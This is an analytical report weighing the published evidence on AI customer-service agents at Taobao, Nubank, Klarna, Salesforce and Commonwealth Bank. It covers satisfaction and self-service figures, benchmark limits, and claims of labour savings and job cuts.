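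Emotional escalations were rarer but did more damage per chat. They tended to come late, after frustration had built up. Workers who took over after one sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model judged 44% of them proactive, compared with 58% after a technical escalation. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems beyond saving. But the differences are modest, and workers who arrive late may simply have fewer questions left to ask.

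Taking over earlier seems to help. Ratings fell by 0.52 points when workers stepped in on their own initiative, compared with 0.93 when they waited for the frustration alarm. But workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked those they thought they could rescue. A company could test this by randomly varying the alarm's sensitivity.

Alibaba could also have some workers only supervise the software. They might notice frustration sooner but would spend their shifts with customers the software had already annoyed. The company might also lose the improvement in ineligible chats, which depended on the same people doing both jobs.

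### About 2% of chats without a worker

Eligible chats made up 5.8% of the total, and the agent finished 35.0% of those it handled. If every worker had the agent, it would finish 2.0% of all chats alone (0.058 × 0.350), or about 20,000 on one of Taobao's busiest days, with a million chats. If 43% of those customers came back within a week, as customers did on average, the agent would finish only about 1.2% of all chats with no worker involved and no return visit that week.

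Alibaba gave the agent only 5.8% of chats, so even a perfect agent could not have finished more than that. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and an agent built today could probably take a wider range of chats and finish more of them. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the test ended, so it evidently expected the agent to be worthwhile. A company that reports how well its software does on the chats it handles should also report what share of all chats those are.

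### Nubank's five agents

Nubank has given agents a wider range of work. Gupta and colleagues, who all worked for the bank during the project, report live tests of five agents that cover card delivery, card management, credit limits, overdue loans and explanations of the bank's products. In each test, some customers got the new agent and others the older support software.

The card-delivery agent handles questions such as "Where is my card?" It retrieves the tracking data and compares them with the expected delivery date. If the card is late, it asks the customer questions based on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If this does not resolve the problem, it can order a new card.

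The older version could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a worker. The team tried ten new variants, starting each with 1% of customers, and gradually gave the agent tools and written procedures and shortened its replies. Letting the agent replace cards was probably important for self-service, because card replacement was the most common solution and no longer needed a worker.

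| Agent | Satisfaction compared with older software | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Self-service rate compared with older software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

All figures are in percentage points. Satisfaction refers to Nubank's transactional net promoter score. A rise of 37 could mean 20 more promoters and 17 fewer detractors per 100 customers who answered.

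In some of these areas, the older software scored far below human experts. The card-delivery agent gained 37 points over its predecessor and still scored 10 below the experts, so the predecessor must have been about 47 points below them. By the same calculation, the older debt-management software was about 64 points below, and the older credit-limit software about 12. The gains were generally largest where the older software had scored lowest.

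The 29-point rise in self-service is also much larger than the other changes, which range from a small fall in product explanation to a rise of 7.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures of requests to the language model.

### Staff savings that nobody measured

Of every 1,000 customers asking about a card delivery, the new agent handled 290 more without a worker than the older software did. Gupta and colleagues write that such gains lead directly to lower operating costs, but they measured neither costs nor staff hours. They compared the agent with older software, so their results cannot show how much work it saves compared with having workers answer everyone.

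Nubank also published the change in the self-service rate without the rate itself. A 29-point rise could be from 20% to 49%, which would leave 51% of customers needing a worker, or from 65% to 94%, which would leave 6%. The remaining cases may also take longer than average, as in the call-centre example earlier.

The published results also omit the number of customers in each test and any measure of uncertainty. Chance is unlikely to explain effects as large as 37 points at a bank of this size, but it could matter for changes of two or three points. The card-delivery results include no figure for repeat contact, so some customers counted as self-service may have contacted the bank again the next day.

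### How a handover can raise the agent's score

A company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by passing customers with hard questions to workers, but this lowers the self-service rate. Suppose 100 customers contact a bank, and the agent's net promoter score is +60 among the 80 with easy questions and −40 among the 20 with hard ones.

| Arrangement | Self-service rate | Agent's score | Score across all customers |
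| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent keeps everyone | 100% | +40 | +40 |
| Workers take the hard cases and score +20 with them | 80% | +60 | +52 |
| Workers take the hard cases too late and score −40 | 80% | +60 | +40 |

The agent's score rises by 20 points in both of the last two rows, although its answers have not improved. Customers benefit only if the workers handle the hard cases better than the agent did. The emotional escalations at Taobao suggest that workers may not do better when the handover comes late. A company should therefore survey everyone who started a conversation, including those transferred to a worker, and report one score for all of them.

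Nubank measures satisfaction with its agents and its human experts separately, and it added a feature that detects frustrated customers and transfers them to humans early. These transfers could account for part of the gain in the agents' satisfaction scores. They cannot easily account for all of the gain in card delivery, where self-service also rose, because the new agent must have kept many customers whom the older one would have transferred.

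The card-delivery agent transfers the harder cases to human experts, so the gap between them could be wider than 10 points if both handled the same cases. Nubank could test this by sending a random sample of new conversations straight to the experts.

### Testing an agent before customers see it

Trying every version on real customers is slow and risky, so Nubank first tested its agents on real and simulated conversations that a language model graded. Each grader checked one thing, such as whether the agent had collected a complete address before ordering a replacement card.

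Three analysts labelled example conversations, and the team used their labels and explanations to refine the graders' instructions. In the four tests with published results, the graders then agreed with the analysts' majority verdict in 73% to 89% of cases. The graders were too unreliable to judge a single conversation but reliable enough to compare averages.

For card delivery, the test results predicted live results well. The two versions that did best in testing, with failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points below the original's, also raised customer satisfaction the most. A version that barely improved in testing raised satisfaction very little. This evidence is useful but limited to about ten related versions of one agent. The team also used the test scores to discard weak candidates, so it did not learn whether customers would have liked some of them.

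The relationship between test failures and customer satisfaction does not carry over from one agent to another. The debt-management agent reduced test failures by 3.5 points but raised satisfaction by 40. The credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by 11 and 15 points but raised satisfaction by only 4.5. A company can use this kind of test to choose between versions of the same agent, but not to predict how much customers will like a different agent.

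The tests also revealed problems when the team replaced the underlying model. GPT-4.1 had looked up a customer's details without an explicit instruction, but GPT-5 did so only after the team added one. With that change, the GPT-5 version did better than the GPT-4.1 version in most tests and with customers, though its replies were wordier.

### Public tests and what they leave out

Buyers who cannot run their own tests may look at public ones. One widely used test is τ-bench, launched in 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight, and the agent has to carry it out using a mock company's database and rules. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the database ends up exactly right and its replies contain all the required information.

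Scores vary widely between versions of the test. On technical support for a phone company, the best models reach 99.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, so this version is no longer useful for comparing them. A newer banking version is much harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and then take several actions in the right order, such as freezing a card, opening a dispute and issuing a temporary credit. When Sierra's *τ³-Bench* introduced this version in March 2026, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks. By December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

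In the original banking test, the best model completed only 40% of tasks even when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. Phone calls were also harder than written chats. In March, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks with realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. A buyer that wants to automate a phone line therefore has reason to be wary of scores from text chats.

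An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, found that reliability on the banking tasks fell sharply when agents had to repeat them. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt will succeed four times in a row only 66% of the time. A bank with thousands of identical requests a day would see many failures even from an agent that had passed the test once.

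An agent's performance depends on its design as well as its model, so companies still have to pay for skilled engineering to get a good one. In September 2026, Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* tested whether AI could build a service agent from a company's records and a simulated client's answers. The best system working alone produced agents that passed 23.9% of the tasks, compared with 82.2% when it worked with an engineer who knew the business well. The AI systems asked the client at most four questions, even when only the client knew 20 or more of the requirements.

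Simulated customers are also easier to serve than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. Compared with these people, the language models simulating customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of complaining, so agents succeeded more often with them.

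Zhou and colleagues also found that the pass-or-fail score had little to do with how people rated the conversation. An agent can leave the database correct and still annoy the customer, as Taobao's agent did when it finished chats on its own. The study's participants were acting out someone else's problem, so they had less reason to be angry than a customer whose own refund was short.

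## Klarna's claim that its chatbot does the work of hundreds of people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has made larger claims than Alibaba or Nubank. Unlike them, it has not published a comparison of customers who got a new agent with customers who did not. In February 2024, it announced that after one month its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time workers. By November 2025, the figure had risen to 853. These numbers are plausible as measures of workload, but the savings are much harder to confirm. Klarna's service costs fell about as fast in the year before the chatbot's launch as in the year after it, and they have since risen.

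### The claims from 2024 to 2026

Klarna's chatbot, which the company calls its AI assistant, talks to customers itself and can manage refunds and returns, so it is an autonomous agent rather than a tool for workers. The table compares the first month's results with later figures. The first month's results come from Klarna's announcement and from *Klarna*, published by OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model. The May 2025 figures come from a report by the trade publication CX Dive (2025), and the November figures come from its coverage of a call with investors (CX Dive, 2025).

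| Measure | First month, early 2024 | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 2.3 million | No update |
| Share of customer-service chats | Two-thirds | Two-thirds of all inquiries (May 2025) |
| Workload, in full-time workers | 700 | 853 (November 2025) |
| Time for a customer to resolve an issue | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Under 2 minutes (May 2025) |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% | Down 25% (May 2025) |
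| Customer satisfaction | On a par with workers | Steady (May 2025) |
| Financial effect | $40 million more profit expected in 2024 | $60 million saved (November 2025) |

Some of the May 2025 figures look like the first month's results repeated. A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82%, the same as the first month's fall from 11 minutes to 2. The spokesperson also attributed the 25% drop in repeat issues to faster service, whereas the original announcement attributed it to greater accuracy. Klarna has not published the actual rate of repeat inquiries. A fall from 40% to 30% would save far more work than a fall from 4% to 3%, though both are drops of 25%.

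The chatbot also probably gets easier questions than the workers do. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that Klarna's software takes common, simple requests, and that customers generally stay satisfied when a company automates the right ones. If so, easier questions explain some of the difference between 2 minutes and 11 minutes. Klarna also did not report how many of the 2.3 million conversations solved the customer's problem.

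Klarna had a reason to present the results favourably. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the company was approaching profitability after steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock-market listing. Klarna listed in New York in September 2025. Its results announcements for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 contain no new figure for the chatbot's workload or savings.

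### Checking the 700

A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one full-time employee does, so a figure of 700 full-time equivalents does not necessarily mean that 700 people lost their jobs.

At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations last about 422,000 hours in total. Divided among 700 people, that is about 600 hours each in a month, nearly four times a full-time month of 160 hours. The figures are consistent only if workers handled several chats at once or the 11 minutes included time when nobody was working on the problem.

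The 11 minutes probably includes some waiting, because Klarna described how long customers took to resolve an issue, which could include time spent waiting for a reply. Klarna's workers probably also handled several chats at once, as workers at Taobao had about three open at a time. The table shows how many full-time workers Klarna would have needed for 2.3 million conversations of 11 minutes, assuming each worker was busy for all 160 hours.

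| Chats open at once | Working time per chat | Full-time workers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 minutes | 2,635 |
| 2 | 5.5 minutes | 1,318 |
| 3 | 3.7 minutes | 878 |
| 4 | 2.8 minutes | 659 |

Klarna's figure of 700 agents falls between the last two rows and implies just under three minutes of labour per conversation. That is reasonable for simple questions about payments and refunds, so the claim passes this basic check.

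Klarna's figure passes the check, but the chatbot may still have saved less than 700 people's work. Some customers may have needed a worker afterwards, and others may have asked questions they would never have taken to a person. If a quarter of the conversations fell into these two groups, the chatbot would have replaced the work of about 525 people, using Klarna's figure of three minutes per conversation. Klarna may already have allowed for this, but it has not published its method.

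Klarna's figure rose 22%, from 700 to 853. The chatbot's reported share of inquiries was still about two-thirds in May 2025, so the increase may simply reflect more customers asking questions. It is weak evidence that the chatbot can now handle a wider range of problems.

### What $57,000 or $70,000 per worker would have to cover

The $40 million forecast comes to about $57,000 for each of the 700 full-time equivalents. The later figures, $60 million and 853 full-time equivalents, come to about $70,000 each. Over a full-time year of 1,920 hours, the savings are about $30 an hour for the forecast and $37 an hour for the later figures.

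If the savings came only from labour, each figure would have to cover much more than a worker's salary. Employers also pay payroll taxes and pay for holidays, sick leave, training, supervision, software and office space, while a company that outsources the work pays the outsourcing firm's overheads and profit. Klarna would then have to subtract its spending on the chatbot, including language-model fees and the wages of the people who build and check it.

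If a worker cost Klarna $40,000 a year in total, an invented figure, 700 workers would cost $28 million, and replacing them could not save $40 million even if the chatbot were free. The other $12 million would have to come from gains such as lower turnover among the remaining staff or extra sales to satisfied customers. Klarna described the $40 million as an improvement in profit, which could include such gains, but the $60 million as a saving, so the two amounts may not measure the same thing.

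It is also unclear whether the chatbot saved the $60 million in one year or since its launch. CX Dive attributed the figure to chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski without specifying the period. An annual saving of $60 million would be 50% above the 2024 forecast of $40 million, although the workload had grown by only 22%. If $60 million was the total since launch, the chatbot had fallen behind the forecast, because at $40 million a year it would have saved roughly $75 million by the time of the call.

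Spread over the nearly 22 months since launch, $60 million is about $43,000 per full-time equivalent per year, not $70,000, which matters to anyone using Klarna as a benchmark.

### Service costs before and after the launch

The closest public measure of Klarna's spending on support is the customer service and operations line in its accounts, which also includes operational work. The annual figures below come from Klarna's listing prospectus, as reported by Fintech Takes (2025), a financial technology newsletter. The quarterly figures come from CX Dive, Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) and the company's announcement for the second quarter of 2026.

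| Comparison | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 and 2023 | $287 million | $240 million | −16% |
| 2023 and 2024 | $240 million | $203 million | −15% |
| First quarters of 2024 and 2025 | $57 million | $51 million | −11% |
| Third quarters of 2024 and 2025 | $44 million | $53 million | +20% |
| Second quarters of 2025 and 2026 | $51 million | $58 million | +14% |

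The $37 million fall in 2024 is close to the $40 million that Klarna had predicted from the chatbot. But Fintech Takes points out that costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the chatbot existed. If they had fallen by the same percentage in 2024, they would have reached $201 million, close to the actual $203 million.

The chatbot may still have saved money. Companies usually make the easiest cuts first, so Klarna might have struggled to repeat the 2023 reduction without new software. The value of purchases through Klarna also rose by 27% between 2022 and 2024. More purchases normally bring more questions, so total costs could rise even if Klarna saved money on each customer.

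That may be happening now. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna's service costs were 14% higher than a year earlier, but revenue was 27% higher, so service costs fell from 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. Revenue is an imperfect guide to support work, though, because a company can earn more from each customer without answering more questions. The number of active customers rose by only 8%, so service costs per active customer rose by about 5%.

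Exchange rates account for part of the rise in costs. Klarna has many of its costs in Europe but reports in dollars, so a weaker dollar makes those costs look higher. According to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), adjusted operating expenses rose by 9%, and currency movements caused six percentage points of that. Adjusted service costs rose from $47 million to $48 million, or about 2%. If currency movements also added six points to service costs, those costs would otherwise have fallen by about 4%.

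Klarna's sale of its online checkout business in 2024 does not affect the third-quarter comparison of service costs, because those costs did not change when Klarna (2025) adjusted its figures for the sale. New products may have added customer-service work. The number of people actively using the Klarna Card rose from 1.3 million to 6.5 million in the year to mid-2026, and card users can have problems that instalment customers do not, such as a lost card or a declined payment.

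The accounts have no comparison group, so they do not separate the chatbot's effect from that of any of these changes. The chatbot could have saved $60 million a year, but only in costs that Klarna would otherwise have paid. Service and operations cost about $210 million in the year to September 2025, so Klarna would have to assume that they would have cost about $270 million without the chatbot, which outsiders cannot test.

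### A lower cost per transaction

CX Dive reported that Klarna's customer-service cost per transaction fell by 40%, from 32 cents in the first quarter of 2023 to 19 cents in the first quarter of 2025. That period began about a year before the chatbot's launch, so the fall includes savings from before customers could use it.

The cost per transaction can also fall without any saving on support. If Klarna had spent the same amount on service while the number of transactions grew by 68%, the cost per transaction would have fallen by the same 40%. Transactions are payments, and some payments generate far fewer requests for help than others. Someone who buys groceries with a Klarna Card every day adds many transactions and may never contact the company, while a returned sofa can require several conversations.

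This matters more as Klarna's business changes. By October 2025, card payments made up 15% of its transactions. Dividing service costs by the daily transactions Klarna reports gives about 17 cents per transaction for the third quarter of 2025 and about the same for the second quarter of 2026. Both estimates are rough because Klarna rounds its daily figure and does not state the period it covers. They suggest the cost per transaction has kept falling since early 2025, though much more slowly. The cost per solved problem would be a better measure, but Klarna has not published it.

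### Why Klarna started hiring service workers again

In May 2025, Klarna said it was recruiting customer-service workers and wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. It told CX Dive it was looking for "empathy, expertise, and real conversations". That month, it also reported that the chatbot had reduced costs while customer satisfaction stayed steady.

These statements are compatible because an average satisfaction score can stay the same if the chatbot handles simple questions well and a smaller group with difficult problems gets worse service. Klarna could have published separate scores for customers who stayed with the chatbot and those who moved to a worker, which would have shown whether the second group was unhappy.

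Siemiatkowski was more critical of the strategy that September, telling Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had been trying to correct this for six months. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) describes a concern broader than the chatbot, that Klarna had cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement. Siemiatkowski also said that investors would care more about growth than about small savings. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

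The figures do not show that the chatbot failed, although some accounts treat the hiring as evidence that it did. Klarna never moved all its customer service to software, because workers still handled about a third of chats in the first month. The chatbot kept its two-thirds share in May 2025, and its reported workload was higher in November. Klarna seems to have concluded that it had cut too far into the remaining third of chats, which involved the harder problems.

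The new jobs may also differ from the old ones. Value the Markets' *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* describes a pilot in which gig-style contractors answer the questions that the chatbot does not. It reports that this lets Klarna match staffing to demand and avoid the overheads of full-time staff, while roles that once came with permanent contracts and benefits become flexible. Value the Markets is an investment site and a weaker source than Klarna's accounts, and the scale of the pilot is unclear.

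If Klarna expands the pilot, its future savings will be even harder to attribute to software. Suppose a permanent worker costs $25 for each hour on shift and spends 45 minutes of it helping customers. A contractor paid the same rate for only those 45 minutes costs $18.75, so Klarna would save 25% even if the chatbot didn't improve.

### Klarna's own employees and its service workers

Klarna's workforce has halved since 2022. News reports often mention this alongside the 700 figure, but the two numbers measure different things. The workforce figure counts Klarna's full-time employees in every department, including engineering and marketing. It leaves out contractors and customer-service agents employed by outsourcing firms.

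| Date | Klarna's own employees | Change since the previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | −21% |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | −21% |
| 2025 | 2,907 | −15% |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Klarna's listing prospectus, as reported by Banking Dive (2025), and the last figure comes from Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* (2025). The workforce fell by 2,620 people, or 47%, and about 45% of that drop happened in 2023, before the customer-service chatbot launched. In the prospectus, Klarna attributed the smaller workforce to its decision to reduce staff and use AI across the business, so the chatbot is at most part of the explanation.

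According to Entrepreneur, Klarna reduced its workforce by not replacing people who left. This is plausible, because a company that loses a fifth of its employees each year can shrink this quickly if it stops hiring. However, CX Dive reported that Klarna also laid off workers. The wage bill may not have halved along with the workforce. Siemiatkowski told Fortune (2024) that the bill was shrinking, but that employees would receive part of the gains from AI through faster pay rises.

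There is much less evidence about the service workers. According to a short summary on the website Sumability, Klarna's customer-service staff was expected to fall by 700, from 3,000 to 2,300. If Klarna had employed all 3,000 directly, they would have made up more than two-thirds of its workforce at the end of 2023, so many were probably contractors or outsourced staff, whose departure would not appear in the table above.

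If the figure of 3,000 is right, the chatbot took two-thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the service work. The gap would make sense if workers kept the longer chats, as in the earlier call-centre example, and also handled phone calls and emails.

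## Two support job cuts: Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna measured its chatbot's work in full-time equivalents, which do not measure job losses. Two other companies have linked cuts in support jobs to AI. Salesforce, an American business-software company, said in 2025 that its support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced 45 customer-service job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August. Neither company published enough data to show how much human work the software had replaced.

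### How 9,000 support staff became 5,000

Salesforce put Agentforce, its own autonomous agent, on its help website in October 2024. Chief executive Marc Benioff described the results on a podcast the following year, as reported in ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. He said Agentforce and human workers had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, with "about the same" satisfaction scores. He said he had therefore cut support "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000".

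Salesforce's own statements sound milder. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, the company told reporters that it had moved hundreds of employees into areas such as sales and professional services and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. It also told People Matters, a trade publication, that it was not actively cutting roles.

By mid-2025, Salesforce had moved 500 support engineers to other jobs, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. If few others moved before Benioff spoke, about 3,500 people left the support team in some other way. Normal departures could account for all of them only if nearly four in ten of the original 9,000 left within about a year. That is possible, but Salesforce's statements do not show how many of the 4,000 transferred, resigned or were dismissed.

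### Support cases fell by only 5%

Benioff said that the "same interactions are still happening", with half of them now going to software, as quoted in VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). If so, the original 9,000 people would have handled all 3 million conversations, and a team of 5,000 could handle the other half without working any faster.

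Other figures from Salesforce suggest that far fewer of the 3 million would have reached a worker. VentureBeat reported that support cases had fallen by only 5% by mid-2025. Salesforce says its help site gets more than 60 million visits a year, while its support team receives about two million requests. The workers' 1.5 million conversations over nine months also equal a rate of two million a year. Many people who asked Agentforce a question would therefore probably have searched the help articles instead of contacting a worker.

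The table compares the workload per person under the two accounts. It treats a case and a conversation as the same thing, although Salesforce may count them differently.

| Assumption about earlier volume | Per person in nine months, before | Per person in nine months, after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers would have handled all 3 million | 333 | 300 | −10% |
| Workers' cases fell by 5% | 175 | 300 | +71% |

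An increase of 71% is hard to believe without a large change in how people worked. Cases may have fallen further by the time Benioff spoke, or many of the 9,000 may have done work other than answering customers. Customers may also have waited longer. The explanation matters to any company that hopes to copy Salesforce, because software that mostly replaces searches will not free nearly half of its support staff.

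### Why the resolution rate fell from 84% to 63%

Salesforce has published several resolution rates for Agentforce on its help site. They come from Salesforce (2025), VentureBeat, a Salesforce article on its workforce and the company's case study of itself.

| When | Conversations | Resolution rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 380,000 | 84% |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | 84% |
| About a year after launch | 2.6 million | 63% |
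| 2026 | More than 5 million | More than 63% |

In an article on its support metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a human, a measure known as containment. The company separately counts cases in which the customer confirms that Agentforce solved the problem. That count would be a much better guide to Agentforce's performance, but Salesforce's headline rates do not use it.

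Salesforce may have calculated the 84% by a different rule. In February 2025, it also reported that only 2% of requests needed a human, which leaves 14% neither resolved nor escalated. The only third category in the later definitions is for people who leave before asking a question, and Salesforce does not count them as having started a conversation. The mid-2025 figures are also inconsistent. Tableau, which Salesforce owns, gave rates of "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" in the same paragraph.

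If the rates are running totals and use the same definition, the agent resolved only about half of the 1.6 million conversations added between the second and third rows. A wider range of users and questions could explain part of that drop. Salesforce began with a tenth of its traffic, in English, then expanded. Its Japanese service resolved 86% of the first 12,000 conversations, according to Salesforce's *1 Million Support Requests Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started*. The updated version, *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started*, gives a rate of 77% after more than 50,000. The trade site Salesforce Ben also reports that the help agent's accuracy dropped when Salesforce made it generally available.

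A lower rate can also mean better service. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat the team celebrated when Agentforce handed only 1% of conversations to workers. The team then read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while Agentforce kept offering help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a worker, and handoffs rose to about 5%. Joe Inzerillo, the chief digital officer, said customer satisfaction also rose. Under the published definition, a customer who gave up on the earlier version counted as a resolution.

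### Satisfaction, savings and the figures for 2026

In April 2026, Salesforce (2026) still reported that Agentforce's satisfaction scores matched those of human agents, but it did not publish the scores or the share of customers who gave a rating. The scores are also difficult to compare because human agents probably get harder questions. HR Dive reported that Benioff told investors there was "a lot that cannot be resolved" automatically and had to go to humans.

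In mid-2025, Salesforce expected Agentforce to be saving $50 million a year by the end of its financial year. That is $12,500 for each of 4,000 jobs, less than most support engineers earn, but $100,000 for each of the 500 people Salesforce had moved. The forecast may therefore refer to those 500. Salesforce still employed them, though, so at least part of the cost moved to other departments. The updated version of the post omits the savings figure.

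Some former support engineers now work on the AI. According to Salesforce, Zachary Stauber, who manages the help agent, needed to double the team that checks its answers and recruited from the support department. Any estimate of the agent's savings should subtract these employees' wages.

In 2026, Benioff told investors that Agentforce had handled four million inquiries in 15 months and was now handling twice as many as the workers, according to CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*. The workers' volume could have stayed the same, since the ratio would also be two to one if only Agentforce's volume had doubled since 2025. The April article describes engineers who moved into contract renewals and product advice, but gives no updated headcount or support cost.

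Critics questioned the 2025 claims almost immediately. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, reports that a former employee called the company's AI "not ready for primetime". Others pointed out that ServiceNow, a rival, had kept its headcount steady while software handled 75% of its queries. When analysts raised the subject on an earnings call, Benioff replied that it was "hard for everybody to get their head around what's possible" and that some executives in the industry were talking "absolute nonsense", but he did not explain where the 4,000 people had gone.

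Salesforce sells Agentforce, so a large staff reduction at its own help desk also advertises the product. In June 2026, it agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* (Carter, 2026) reports that Salesforce also sells a contact-centre service priced per resolution. These interests give the company a reason to choose favourable figures, though the figures may still be correct.

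### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them in direct banking, after introducing an AI voice bot (Campbell, 2025, *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*). The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff. A spokesman said that technology, including AI, was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help" (Cyber Daily, 2025, *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*).

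The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Market Online, an Australian news site, instead describes the 2,000 as an expected reduction. A forecast would be much weaker grounds for cutting jobs than a measured fall.

Commonwealth Bank workers told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer calls. The union also accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes, and in August it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

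The bank reversed the decision on 21 August. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and promised to review its internal processes. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. According to the Finance Sector Union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

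The union's evidence came from its members' experience, and its public statement contains no call counts. But overtime and team leaders answering calls are consistent with understaffing, and the bank's reversal supports the union's account.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose workers receive 100,000 calls a week. The bank installs a bot that finishes 2,000 calls a week, but the total rises to 105,000 for other reasons. Workers now receive 103,000 calls, 3,000 more than before. The bank could accurately report that the bot saved 2,000 calls, but it would be wrong to conclude that it needed fewer people.

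A reduction of 2,000 calls a week would also be small compared with the work of 45 people. Assuming six minutes per call, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, which is enough work for six or seven people who spend 80% of a 38-hour week on the phone. Calls would have to last about 41 minutes each to keep 45 people busy. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, but then the case for the cuts depended on that forecast.

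### More cuts at the bank in 2026

Commonwealth Bank has since cut many more jobs, mostly outside customer service. It cut about 300 early in 2026, most of them in technology, and announced 176 technology and engineering cuts in July. According to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), the union said in September that another 172 technology roles would be cut, and put the total for the year at more than 1,000.

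The bank replied that more than 500 people whose roles it cut that year had moved to other jobs within the bank. It has also announced a $90 million programme to train employees to work with AI. The union accused it of cutting jobs in Australia and advertising similar ones in India, which the bank denied. If the union is right, not all of these cuts show that software replaced people, and the bank still has to pay for the jobs it moved to India.

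In November, a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks, including Commonwealth Bank, for two days of hearings. AI and offshore job cuts were expected to be a major topic, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). Committee chair Ed Husic had criticised the banks for sending work overseas while announcing healthy profits.

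### Who could check the numbers

| | Salesforce | Commonwealth Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in jobs | From 9,000 to about 5,000 | 45 planned cuts, reversed |
| Main volume figure | 1.5 million AI conversations | 2,000 fewer calls a week |
| What the figure leaves out | How many would otherwise have gone to workers | How many calls still reached workers |
| Who could challenge it | Outsiders could test the answers but not the staffing claim | Workers could see the queue, and their union could go to a tribunal |

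Outsiders can at least try Agentforce themselves. In *Agentforce for Salesforce Help*, a review written six months after a first test, Marshall recalls that the initial experience "left a lot to be desired". Salesforce also publishes weekly performance figures for the agent, which is more than most companies do. But outsiders can't tell from a product test or a count of conversations whether 5,000 people are enough.

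At Commonwealth Bank, the 45 workers facing job cuts could see that the phones were busy, and they could challenge the decision at the tribunal before it took full effect. Without their challenge, the mistake might have shown up only as longer waits after they had left.

### What to measure before cutting jobs

A company can test a voice bot by switching it on for a random half of its callers. It should follow each caller for at least a week and count every later contact, including chats, emails and branch visits. The results in the table are invented and cover only phone calls.

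| Result | Callers without the bot | Callers with the bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of callers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| First calls that the bot finished | 0 | 3,000 |
| First calls that reached workers | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Repeat calls that reached workers within a week | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| All calls that reached workers | 12,000 | 9,600 |
| Average handling time | 6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Workers' total handling time | 1,200 hours | 1,056 hours |

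The bot finishes 30% of first calls but saves only 12% of the work. That saving disappears if the number of callers grows by about 14%. The company therefore also needs a demand forecast, and Commonwealth Bank's managers apparently got theirs wrong.

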